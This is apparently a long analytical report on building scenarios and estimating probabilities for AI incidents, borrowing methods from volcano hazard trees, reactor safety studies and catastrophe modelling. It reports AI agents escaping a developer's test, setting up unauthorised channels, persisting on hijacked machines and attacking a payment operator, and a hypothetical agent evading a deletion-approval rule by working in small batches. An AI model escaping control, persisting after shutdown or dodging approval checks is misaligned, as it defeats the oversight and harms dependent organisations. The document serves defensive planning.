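Suppose specialists disagree about whether models that anyone can download can run a sustained attack from hijacked machines. Sceptics accept the yearly rate of 0.001 in the table, while the others put it at 0.03. Under the higher rate, outages of more than three days occur 0.037 times a year, or once in 27 years. A planner who gives the sceptics' rate a weight of 0.8 and the higher rate 0.2 gets an average of about 0.016 such outages a year, or once in 62 years.

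That average is useful to someone who needs a single number, such as an insurer setting a premium, but it hides too much to guide the choice of preparations. Agents on hijacked machines cause 8% of the long outages if the sceptics are right and 73% if they are wrong. Officials who see both curves can tell that testing the downloadable models would be worth paying for. The weights are judgments, and under deep uncertainty specialists may not agree on them.

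### Event trees at volcanoes

Volcanologists draw event trees during a crisis, when officials have to decide whether to move people out. They have used them at Mount St. Helens, Pinatubo and Montserrat, among other places. A typical tree takes nine questions in order:

- Will the volcano become restless?
- Is rising magma the cause?
- Will the magma erupt?
- How explosive will the eruption be?
- Which hazards will it produce, such as fast flows of hot gas and rock?
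- In which directions will they travel?
- How far will they reach?
- Will a particular person be there?
- Will the hazard kill that person?

Multiplying the answers gives a person's risk of death, which officials can compare with more familiar risks.

The volcanologists can update the tree as the crisis develops. Once they are sure that magma is rising, they set the first two probabilities to 1 and concentrate on whether it will erupt. This depends heavily on the volcano. At Kilauea in Hawaii, more than half of such intrusions lead to an eruption, whereas at large volcanoes with silica-rich magma only one or two in ten episodes of unrest do. AI responders could use a tree in the same way. If they find agents inside a company's network, they know that the agents have escaped and broken in, and the most urgent remaining question is whether ending the agents' runs will stop them.

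Volcanologists deliberately keep branches for rare but very destructive eruptions. They also avoid unnecessary branches, because splitting one outcome into many makes each one look negligible, as happened with the small vent squares at Campi Flegrei.

Computer simulations like those for Campi Flegrei can replace a few broad branches with thousands of cases. In an example from CERG-C, modellers started from the violent 1914 eruption of Sakurajima, a Japanese volcano, and varied the height of the ash column, the amount of ash and the wind. The share of runs in which ash at a given place exceeds a threshold is the conditional probability needed for the exceedance formula.

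If an eruption of this size occurs, Tarumizu City Hall, near the volcano, has about an 8% chance of receiving more than 100 kilograms of ash per square metre. A planner would multiply that chance by the yearly rate of such eruptions to get a yearly rate for ashfall this heavy. The wind usually carries ash east, but the simulations showed a greater risk to the city of Kagoshima in summer, because winds are then weaker and more variable.

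### Estimating reactor accidents without a record

Volcanologists can count past eruptions, but when US officials in the early 1970s wanted to know how likely a reactor was to melt down, no commercial reactor of the types they were studying had done so. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the resulting *Reactor Safety Study*, also called WASH-1400, in 1975. About 60 people worked on it over three years under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. Some officials had doubts from the start. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, one of them, Hanauer, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

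Rasmussen's team broke a meltdown into a series of smaller failures. For example, a pipe might break and let the cooling water escape, and then the emergency cooling might fail. Or a disturbance might force the reactor to shut down, and then the systems that remove the remaining heat might fail. By combining the probabilities of such failures, the team estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It judged that its probabilities could be off by about a factor of five in either direction.

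The operating record was too short to confirm the estimate. US plants had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, but the chance of that would have been about 80% even if the true rate had been one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years.

### The 10-mile and 50-mile zones

In 1976, state radiation officials asked the NRC to name the most severe accident they should plan for. The NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency set up a task force, which declined to choose a single reference event. Collins, Grimes and Galpin (1978) explain in *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency* (NUREG-0396) that accidents would differ in both the kind and the degree of their consequences. The possible choices ranged from an accident too mild to require planning to the worst physically possible.

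The task force also considered setting a probability below which no plan was necessary. It rejected the idea because setting a cutoff would have meant deciding how much risk was acceptable, which it considered outside its remit, and because planners for other emergencies did not use one. It rejected a cost-effectiveness test because, without an accident, nobody could say how much harm a plan would prevent. It based the plans on the consequences of a wide range of accidents, using probability to keep the range reasonable.

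The main question was how far from a plant officials should decide in advance what to do. Federal guides recommended considering protective action, such as sheltering or evacuation, once a person's expected dose reached 1 to 5 rem to the whole body. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and early illness starts at about 50.) Collins and colleagues then compared doses at different distances:

- **Accidents that a plant's safety systems are designed to handle.** Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions for 129 reactor units, they found no site where doses beyond 10 miles would exceed the upper end of the guides. More than 70% of plants stayed below the lower end too.
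- **Melts in which the core burns through the floor.** Doses beyond 10 miles would generally stay below the guides, because the ground would trap much of the radioactive material.
- **Melts that burst the containment building.** Doses could exceed the guides much further away, but most early deaths would occur within about 10 miles.

Across all core melts, the chance of exceeding the guides was about 70% at 2 miles, 40% at 5 miles and 30% at 10 miles. The task force chose a radius of about 10 miles for protecting people from the radioactive cloud.

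The 50-mile zone is meant to limit exposure through contaminated food. Radioactive iodine falls on grass that cows eat, then collects in the thyroids of infants who drink their milk. After an accident within the plant's design limits, thyroid doses from milk were unlikely to exceed the expected federal guide beyond about 50 miles. Under that guide, the task force expected officials to start acting at about 1.5 rem, and it says it would have recommended 25 miles if the existing limit of 10 rem had stayed.

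Neither zone covers every accident. If 30% of melts exceed the guides at 10 miles, the study's figures imply that this would happen about once in 67,000 reactor-years (the report gives 1 in 50,000). The task force accepted that and expected officials to improvise further out, building on their preparations inside the zone. It kept those preparations modest, with no special shelters, no stockpiles of protective equipment for the public and no public participation in drills. It estimated that a release might begin between half an hour and a day after the first failure, and that the cloud might take another one to four hours to travel 10 miles.

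This is the closest precedent for planning for AI incidents from a set of scenarios, although the task force did not calculate a total exceedance rate and choose a radius from it. It mostly asked what would happen if a core melted, so the percentages at 2, 5 and 10 miles would stay the same even if melts were ten times as frequent as the study estimated, though people would need the zones more often. The percentages would change if the study had misjudged how often melts burst the containment or how radioactive material spreads.

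AI planners could ask a similar conditional question: if agents get into a payment operator's network, in what share of scenarios would ending their runs at the developer stop the outage? This would be harder to answer because radioactive material spreads through the air according to known physics and becomes more dilute with distance, while hijacked computers can be anywhere. For AI incidents, the equivalent of a zone would probably be a list of organisations that depend on the same systems, rather than an area on a map.

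### The dispute over the probabilities

Three months before the task force's report appeared, a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis published a review of the *Reactor Safety Study*. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the event-tree method sound and called the study a substantial advance. But they concluded that its error bounds were "greatly understated", and they could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low.

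One of their criticisms concerned failures with a common cause. Suppose two pumps each fail once in every 100 uses. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 uses. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood, the pumps fail together about once in 1,000 uses. An AI planner could make the same mistake by treating an agent and its monitoring system as independent when both run on the same model.

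The panel also pointed out that nobody can prove an event tree complete, and it was not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. The study also made errors that raised its estimate, such as giving little credit to operators who improvise during an accident, so it may have overestimated the risk.

*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* disputes the panel's verdict on the numbers. After comparing the panel's findings with earlier reviews by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, it concludes that the study had probably overestimated the risk and could have underestimated it only by a factor of less than four.

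The NRC sided with the panel, and on 18 January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress in a statement that the commission no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use the study's probabilities to compare one design or accident sequence with another, provided they took the criticisms into account. That distinction is useful for AI planning, where ranking two paths by likelihood may be much easier to defend than giving a yearly rate for either.

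### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down after pumps stopped, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misunderstood the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

The accident cast doubt on the study's headline estimate but did not refute it. US plants were due to reach a total of 500 reactor-years within a few years. At the estimated rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that period was about 2.5%. At the top of the study's error range, it was about 12%. One partial melt is not enough evidence to tell which figure was more accurate.

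The study did better on how an accident might happen. Lewis and colleagues had noted that it identified human error, small losses of coolant and disturbances leading to shutdown as important sources of risk, but complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect that finding. All three contributed to the accident six months later.

Emergency planning had not caught up either. The NRC had required off-site planning only within about 2 miles of the plant, and some of the existing plans used different systems for classifying accidents. On the third day, NRC officials acted on a high radiation reading without confirming it, and they wrongly believed that the plant's waste gas tanks had filled. According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an NRC official named Collins advised the state to evacuate people up to 10 miles downwind, "apparently selecting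 the distance on his own". He was probably the Collins who had co-chaired the task force, in which case the distance matched the one in his own report. A better zone would have settled how far out to plan, but officials would still have had to judge whether the radiation reading justified an evacuation.

The NRC adopted the zones only after the accident. Its staff recommended them on 25 July 1979, according to papers released by NRC (2024). The NRC then endorsed planning for a range of accidents, including core melts, while acknowledging that this could mean significant work for many local governments. It later proposed writing the zones into its regulations. Those regulations still refer readers to the 1978 report for the zones around power reactors, according to a copy on CustomsMobile last checked for updates in August 2026.

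## How scenarios are built when there is no record

Rasmussen's team could list what might fail in a reactor because engineers had designed every pump and valve. AI developers have no comparable design for a model's inner workings, which emerge from training. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop paper, notes that both the structure of AI scenarios and the numbers in them are in dispute. Planners therefore have to decide which scenarios to write down before they can assign probabilities. They can start from the system that might fail, a grid of chosen features, the published literature or a near miss.

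### What a usable scenario contains

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, list five things that a well-formed scenario should state. For a payment operator, they might be:

- Starting cause: an AI agent misreads an instruction to clear out old records.
- Conditions: it is a holiday weekend, and the agent's account can also delete backups.
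- Steps: the agent deletes current records, an overnight job copies the deletion to a second site, and staff find out when banks start calling.
- Barriers: a rule that a human must approve large deletions fails because the agent works in small batches, but an offline copy from the previous week survives.
- Harm: payments stop for four days.

The barriers are particularly useful to a planner because they show where someone could still have stepped in. Other details belong in the scenario if they affect who has to act, with what, or how soon. For example, the holiday weekend matters because fewer staff are on duty, but the name of the city probably doesn't matter.

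A scenario that identifies an initial event is of little use unless it also traces how that event leads to harm. In September 2004, a hazard model for Sumatra allowed for an earthquake of magnitude 9.2. Three months later, an earthquake of that size set off the Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people. The risk analyst Gordon Woo points out in *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019) that the model, like most at the time, covered only ground shaking, so it left out the tsunami.

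### Working through the system

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND if all are necessary and with OR if any one is enough. Suppose payments stop for days only if the operator loses its records AND its backups. It could lose the records because its own agent deletes them OR because intruding agents do. It could lose the backups because the account used to delete the records can delete them too OR because they had been failing unnoticed. Two causes on each side give four combinations, and each is the outline of a scenario. Engineers call the smallest combinations that produce the harm minimal cut sets.

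Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered fault trees and event trees for loss of control but set both aside. They argue that these methods trace harm to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, whereas control may be lost gradually. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the related point that a loss can occur even when every component works properly.

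System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals with such cases by examining commands and feedback instead of broken parts. It has four stages:

1. List the losses that people want to avoid, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, which commands they can give and what information comes back.
3. Ask how each command could become unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

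*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies these stages to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's secret code. One command the paper examines is the order to shut the agent down. Staff might fail to give this order during a leak, give it when there has been no leak, give it too late, or keep the agent switched off for too long afterwards. OpenAI's on-call staff arguably made the first of these mistakes in June 2026, when they advised that the test did not need to stop.

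Carlucci and colleagues studied a similar command at a generic AI developer and found two ways it could come too late. The person responsible might recognise the danger but have to wait for the company's approval procedure, or the warning might be stuck in a queue. A planner would treat these as separate scenarios because the first requires someone with the authority to act alone and the second requires a faster way to get warnings to that person.

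The same researchers used another method to look for harm that builds up through ordinary work. Exceptions to access rules accumulate, staff remove alarms that have never caught anything, and the agents' output grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard. In a scenario that starts this way, no single moment would set off an alarm.

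Some evidence suggests that STPA finds problems people would otherwise miss. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects in a service. Google judged that the same analysis, done at the outset, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But Google made that judgment in hindsight, and it concerned service reliability, not AI agents that evade their limits.

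Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They used language models to suggest some of their scenarios and describe the results as candidates, not a complete list.

The analyst's choice of boundary can exclude whole groups of victims. Mylius drew his boundary around the AI company, and all six of his losses fell on the company, although he notes that a full analysis might include losses to other people. One of his hazards was an agent that creates unauthorised communication channels, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did less than a year later. A planner who relied on this demonstration would have had good reason to watch for a message board, but no reason to prepare a warning for Hugging Face.

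### Crossing a few features

A grid makes planners consider combinations they might otherwise miss. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) built grids for four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each class, they chose three features with two possible values each, then looked for a scenario to fit each of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

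| Axis | The two values | Classes that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone aims at the outcome, or nobody does | Power, biological, cyber |
| Concentration | Access to the AI capability is concentrated, or it is widespread | Loss of control, biological, cyber |
| Autonomy | The AI system takes the decisive step alone, or a human has to approve it | Power, cyber |
| Legitimacy | The user is authorised to use the capability for this purpose, or is not | Power, biological |
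| Type of harm | Tangible or intangible | Loss of control |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems have begun to improve themselves repeatedly, or have not | Loss of control |

In the cyber class, the July attack would count as unintended, concentrated and autonomous, since the agents acted alone and ran under one developer's control. Changing one of these values at a time gives three neighbouring scenarios. If access is widespread, the agents might run on a model that anyone can download, and no developer could switch them off. If someone intends the harm, responders also face an opponent who can adapt. If a human has to approve the decisive step, an engineer might approve a faulty update that an agent wrote, and the response would look more like a product recall.

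Four classes with eight combinations each would make 32 scenarios. The paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations seem to have no scenario. The team took the scenarios from published sources and chose the most severe one when several fitted the same combination.

The researchers wanted varied scenarios because they did not trust anyone's estimates of likelihood. Experts' forecasts of AI progress differ by orders of magnitude, and even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as described. A likelihood cutoff can also exclude the events that a plan for extreme risks is meant to cover. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years.

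Varied scenarios also serve the set's purpose of identifying what governments would need to be able to do. An unlikely scenario can reveal a missing legal power that would be useful in several other scenarios.

The drawback is that an unlikely scenario counts as much as a likely one. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out weights is not neutral, because the mix of scenarios then determines the weighting. A planner could add probabilities to the grid afterwards, but the researchers warn that this brings back the forecasting problem they were trying to avoid.

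They also acknowledge that another team would choose different axes. None of their six axes covers how soon anyone notices an incident, which made a great difference in July. Their preference for severe scenarios may also push the set towards extremes. When they compared the scenarios with five possible worlds that the UK government had described for 2030, every scenario fitted at least two, but the scenarios fitted "Take-off" better than "Slow Burn".

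### Collecting scenarios from the literature

Planners can also use scenarios that other people have already written. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), the Apollo Research team behind *The Loss of Control Playbook*, reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They applied three filters:

1. Does the work contain a scenario, with a detailed account of how the outcome comes about?
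2. Does the scenario count as loss of control under at least one of four published definitions?
3. Is the outcome concrete enough for someone to estimate its economic cost?

Of the 40 scenarios that passed the second filter, 12 passed the third. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, two involved disruption of critical infrastructure, and two involved an engineered pandemic. One each involved war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

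The team sorted the 12 scenarios by severity into its three degrees of loss of control. Eight were "bounded" and four were "strict". None was a "deviation", which the team defined as an event costing less than about $1.4 billion, because the least expensive scenario would cost about $30 billion.

Stix and colleagues infer that writers do not use "loss of control" for small events, which is a sensible conclusion for their purpose of clarifying the term. For a planner, the absence of small events is a reason to be cautious about the literature, because the incidents of 2026 disclosed so far appear to be of that size. A plan built from these 12 scenarios would have had nothing on the scale of the July attack.

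The filters also affected which scenarios were included. Stix and colleagues point out that the cost of extinction is easy to estimate because everyone dies, but they dropped some other scenarios that were too uncertain to estimate meaningfully. They used the same cost figure for severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show an event that does little damage but is very hard to stop. Writers on AI risk also read one another, so 12 scenarios from the literature may contain fewer than 12 independent ideas.

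### Making a near miss worse

A downward counterfactual is a thought about how a past event could have turned out worse. Such thoughts do not come naturally, and Woo cites a finding that when people think about how the past might have gone differently, they imagine something better nine times out of ten.

Woo proposes that a group of analysts search systematically for worse versions of a real event. They ask what small change would have increased the loss, perhaps by 10%, then add further changes until nobody can suggest another plausible one. Woo compares this to a parlour game in which players take turns. The analysts usually change the time of the event, the energy released, the place or the decisions people made.

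Changing one detail of a past event is sometimes enough to produce a much worse scenario. The earthquake that struck Nepal in April 2015 killed about 9,000 people and wrecked about 26,000 classrooms, but schools were closed because it came just before noon on a Saturday. Woo estimates that such an earthquake had about a 20% chance of striking during lessons, and that the death toll might then have exceeded 25,000.

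A planner could worsen the July attack without assuming that the agents were any more capable:

- **Target.** Suppose the agents had broken into a company whose software thousands of hospitals and banks update automatically. Any tampering could then have reached organisations that had never dealt with OpenAI. Responders would have needed a list of the company's customers and a way to warn them all within hours.
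- **Duration.** Suppose the agents' runs had continued and the attack had lasted three weeks instead of about two days. Staff might have had to remove the agents repeatedly while keeping a reduced service going. They would have needed relief teams and perhaps outside help.
- **Time of detection.** Suppose neither company had noticed anything for a month. This alone might not have added much harm, because the agents had already stopped.

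A late discovery matters much more if the runs continue. The agents would have a month to collect passwords and establish themselves on other machines, and ending the runs might no longer end the attack. The planner has reached the hijacked-machine scenario through a series of small changes, and can see that an earlier discovery might have stopped it.

Woo's most striking examples benefit from hindsight. He starts with an EgyptAir pilot who deliberately crashed a plane into the Atlantic after leaving New York in October 1999. He moves the crash nearer the coast, then into Queens, and finally has the pilot turn back and fly into a Manhattan skyscraper. The final version resembles the attacks of 11 September 2001, but an analyst in 1999 could have made thousands of other changes with no way of knowing which ones mattered. It was still possible to imagine such an attack at the time. According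 to an aide cited by Woo, Osama bin Laden thought of it when he heard about the crash.

This kind of search can be useful even if it identifies only the class of event and not the exact one. Woo and Johnson, in *Stochastic Modeling of Possible Pasts to Illuminate Future Risk*, argue that imagining a worse version of MERS, a coronavirus disease, in 2015 would have left the world better prepared for Covid-19. Even without predicting the virus, such a scenario could have exposed the lack of contact tracing in the UK's influenza plan. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* adds that the exercise can speed up decisions that officials might otherwise put off after a near miss.

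The search can only start from known events. Woo acknowledges that his method would not have led anyone to anticipate the 2004 tsunami without knowledge of a large Sumatran earthquake in 1833. The record for AI agents is far shorter, and no plausible change of target, duration or detection would turn the July attack into an engineered pandemic.

### When a set is complete enough

A set of scenarios is complete if every event that could happen fits one of them, but nobody can verify that a set is complete. The Lewis panel made this point about reactor event trees, and Woo says there are no formal criteria for checking the sets of simulated events used in catastrophe models.

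A more useful standard is based on response capabilities, the things a government or firm must be able to do in a crisis. A set of scenarios is complete enough for planning if every capability a plausible event would require is also required by at least one scenario. By this standard, five very different scenarios may be more complete than a hundred variations on the July attack.

Planners can roughly test whether their set of scenarios is broad enough by asking another team to build a set using a different method. If the new scenarios keep adding to the list of capabilities needed, the original set was too narrow. Finding no additions is reassuring only if the teams worked independently, because two teams that read the same papers or asked the same language model for ideas could easily miss the same things.

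A set of scenarios can also be unbalanced. In the mid-2000s, the US government drew up 15 National Planning Scenarios and used them to list the capabilities the country needed. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat. If each scenario counts equally, a capability that helps only against terrorism can appear useful in 80% of cases, while one that helps only in the other three can reach at most 20%. These percentages depend on which scenarios the government chose to write and don't measure how often terrorist attacks occur.

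Mengesha and colleagues add that the scenarios kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed. AI planners should expect their scenarios to become outdated faster. They could review the scenarios on set dates and after any incident that none of them resembles.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

One scenario for the coming year is that an AI system stops a country's card payments for three days. A more detailed scenario is that a contractor gives an AI agent too much access, the agent corrupts a software update, and card payments stop for three days. The detailed scenario can't be more likely than the first, even though it may seem so, because every case of it is also a case of the first.

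Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a specific scenario to be more likely than a broader event that includes it. In a 1983 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although its question covered far fewer floods. A cause makes an event easier to imagine, and people tend to mistake that ease for probability.

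Scenario planning is especially prone to this mistake because a usable scenario needs causes and steps. If a story has five steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has about a 17% chance of happening. A reader who finds each step convincing may still think the outcome is probable.

Planners can avoid this by using the detailed story to work out what responders would need, and assigning the probability to the broader class of events the story represents. The contractor's story might stand for every incident in which an agent with too much access damages a payment system. The planner would then estimate how often such incidents occur, whether or not a contractor is to blame.

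### Estimating the chance of something new

Biologists who catch many species only once in a survey can infer that they have probably missed others. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, turns this idea into a formula:

P(next event is of a new type) ≈ N₁ / N

The estimated chance that the next event will be of an unseen type is N₁ / N, where N is the number of events so far and N₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a planner has records of 20 AI incidents, in which three types have occurred four times each and eight types have occurred once each. The estimate is then 8 / 20, or 40%.

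Of the 20 incidents, eight would each have been new had it happened last, because none of the other 19 was of the same type. If the next incident comes from the same source as the others, the chance that it will be new should also be about eight in 20.

That condition does not hold for AI. The formula assumes that incidents are independent and that the chance of each type stays the same, but new models and new permissions can allow types of incident that were impossible a year earlier. Incidents can also share a cause, as Anthropic's four did when staff mistakenly connected tests to the internet. Counting them separately could make future incidents look more likely to repeat past types than they are.

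The estimate also depends on how planners define a type. If they decide that four of the eight single incidents are two pairs of the same type, N₁ falls to four and the estimate drops to 20%. If they describe every incident in enough detail, all 20 become unique and the estimate rises to 100%. Companies often do not reveal the root cause of an incident, which makes the sorting harder.

Even with a reliable estimate, planners would not know how much harm to expect. If there is a 40% chance of a new type, that type might be an unfamiliar way of deleting files or the first attack that nobody can stop. The calculation is most useful as a check on overconfidence. If many types have occurred only once, planners have little reason to think their list covers the next incident.

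### A scenario called "other"

A planner could add a final scenario called "other" to cover whatever the set has missed. In the earlier payment example, outages of more than three days occurred 0.0109 times a year. Adding 0.002 for unknown causes would raise the total to 0.0129 and shorten the average interval from 92 years to 78. The arithmetic is sound, but the planner has no good way to choose 0.002 over 0.02.

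People also tend to give the "other" category too little probability. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, with a branch for all other problems. When the researchers removed several major branches, people moved only a small part of the missing causes' probability to "other", when they should have moved all of it. Someone planning for AI incidents could make the same mistake when estimating the probability of "other" after studying a detailed set of scenarios.

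The bigger problem is that "other" has no steps or barriers, so responders can't use it to decide whom to call or what to switch off. It may justify keeping some money and staff in reserve, but planners can't tell from it what kind they will need.

A scenario with a known harm and an unknown cause is more useful, because it raises questions that would also arise in many incidents nobody has thought to write down. Suppose card payments have stopped across a country, some staff suspect an AI agent, and nobody will be able to confirm it for two days. The planner can ask how people will buy food, who is in charge before the cause is known, and whether the operator should restore systems that an intruder may still control.

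## Probabilities for events that have never happened

Planners can work out how people would buy food during a card outage without knowing how likely the outage is, but they usually need a probability to decide how much to spend on preparing for it. The rates in the earlier payment example were only illustrations. Planners have no past outages caused by an AI system to count, so they have to base real estimates on indirect evidence and judgment.

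### What such a probability means

The probability of an unprecedented event describes how strongly a person expects it, given what that person knows, whereas the probability of a flood on a river with a century of records describes how often the river has flooded. Suppose a forecaster can choose between two lottery tickets with the same prize. One pays out if an AI system stops a country's card payments next year, and the other pays out if someone draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If the forecaster has no preference when five of the balls are red, their probability for the outage is 5%.

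A single outcome cannot show whether a 5% forecast was right, but researchers can check the forecaster on other questions. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and likewise for other percentages. Good calibration on forecasts of next year's cybercrime losses is a weak reason to trust a person's judgment about an unprecedented outage, because too few rare events occur to check calibration on them.

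Readers also need to know which question the forecasters answered. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts called LEAP, reported a figure of 23% for a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked the experts what share of the panel would say that AI had followed this scenario, and 23% was the average answer. An expert could give that answer while thinking the scenario very unlikely. After a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a forum post about the panel, objected that the figure was not a probability, the institute corrected its wording.

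### What planners can infer from an empty record

Suppose a type of AI system has worked in payments for ten years without causing a major outage. If p is the yearly chance of an outage and the years are independent, the chance of ten years without one is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 26%, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 26%. The true rate could be higher, but then the chance of ten years without an outage would have been less than 1 in 20.

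Laplace's rule gives a best estimate rather than an upper bound. It adds two imaginary years to the ten-year record, one with an outage and one without: (0 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 8.3%. The rule assumes at the outset that every yearly rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. The Jeffreys prior gives more initial weight to very low and very high rates, which amounts to adding half a year of each kind: (0 + 0.5) / (10 + 1) = 4.5%.

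| Years without an event | 95% upper bound | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 33% | 25% |
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

All three calculations assume that conditions stay the same, which is a poor assumption for AI. A planner who counts only the time since agents gained their present abilities and permissions may have a year of records or less, and the figures for one year are too far apart to be much use. Counting more years would include older systems that could not have caused the outage.

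Records can also be less complete than they look. Geologists long knew of two enormous eruptions at Campi Flegrei, about 39,000 and 15,000 years ago. *Long-Term Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Assessment Using Open and Non-open Data* (Tierz, 2020) describes the recent discovery of a third, about 29,000 years ago. That discovery cuts the average interval between eruptions from 24,000 years to 12,000. An undisclosed AI incident could change a probability estimate just as much.

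Even a fairly long record without an accident can't show on its own that one is very unlikely. Rasmussen's team had 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which gives an upper bound of about 1.5% a year per reactor, roughly 300 times the team's own estimate. The team reached its estimate by also using what engineers knew about the reactors' parts.

### Estimating one step at a time

AI planners can add information in a similar way, by splitting an unprecedented event into conditional steps, as in an event tree. Some of those steps will have happened before. For agents that stop payments from hijacked machines, the steps and some invented probabilities might be:

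1. Agents escape from a developer's test during the year: 0.5.
2. Having escaped, they set themselves up on outside machines: 0.1.
3. Having done so, they keep running after the developer ends the test: 0.3.
4. Still running, they stop a payment operator for more than three days: 0.02.

The product is 0.0003, or about once in 3,300 years. The incidents of 2026 provide evidence about the escape, and the operator's recovery exercises and past intrusions by human hackers provide some about the outage. Similarly, when a volcano has few recorded eruptions, volcanologists borrow data from analogue volcanoes, which according to Tierz are similar enough to treat as partly interchangeable with the one they are studying.

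The two middle steps depend almost entirely on judgment, and errors in them multiply. If the true values are 0.3 and 0.9, each estimate is too low by a factor of three, and the total is too low by a factor of nine. A planner who sees the steps separately at least knows which ones to investigate.

### Asking experts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability judgments. In informal meetings, groups often adopt the opinion of their most senior or most confident member, so in elicitation the experts usually write down their own estimates before hearing anyone else's.

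The IDEA protocol is named after its four stages: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives four figures: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident the expert is that the true value lies between the first two. The experts then compare their reasons, which often reveals that some of them understood the question differently. They revise their estimates privately, without having to reach a consensus, and the organisers combine the results.

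The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to weight experts by their performance. The organisers mix in seed questions whose answers they know but the experts do not. For each quantity, experts give a range they are 90% sure contains the true value. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss the true value about twice. An expert whose ranges miss ten times is overconfident and gets little or no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those who give narrower ranges get more weight.

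For AI incidents, seed questions might cover how many malicious software packages a code library removed last year, or how long companies took to discover past intrusions. Someone who answers these well has shown they can judge uncertainty in a related field, but nobody can test whether this ability extends to the first attack that a developer cannot stop.

### Combining three estimates

Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a long AI-caused payment outage at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. Their arithmetic mean is 7.0%. An analyst could instead take the geometric mean of the odds. Converting each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), gives about 0.001, 0.0101 and 0.25. The cube root of their product is about 0.0136, which converts back to a probability of 1.3%.

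The highest estimate dominates the arithmetic mean. If the most sceptical expert changes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic mean stays at 7.0%, but the geometric mean falls by half, to 0.6%. The arithmetic mean suits a planner who thinks one expert has the right model of the problem but cannot tell which. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three experts are making rough guesses from similar evidence and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

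Cooke's weights could move the result further than either choice. If the three experts' weights from the seed questions were 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the pooled estimate would be 0.37%. Reversing the order of the weights would raise it to 14.3%.

The choice between the two means affects only some decisions. Suppose an offline copy of the payment records costs $1 million a year and would prevent $200 million of losses in a long outage. On average it pays for itself if the yearly chance of such an outage exceeds 0.5%, and both means are above that. A measure with the same benefit that costs $10 million a year pays for itself only if the chance exceeds 5%. The arithmetic mean is above that threshold but the geometric mean is below it, so the planner should look at why the experts disagree before relying on either.

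### What surveys of AI experts have found

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey to compare different AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks, experts with relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

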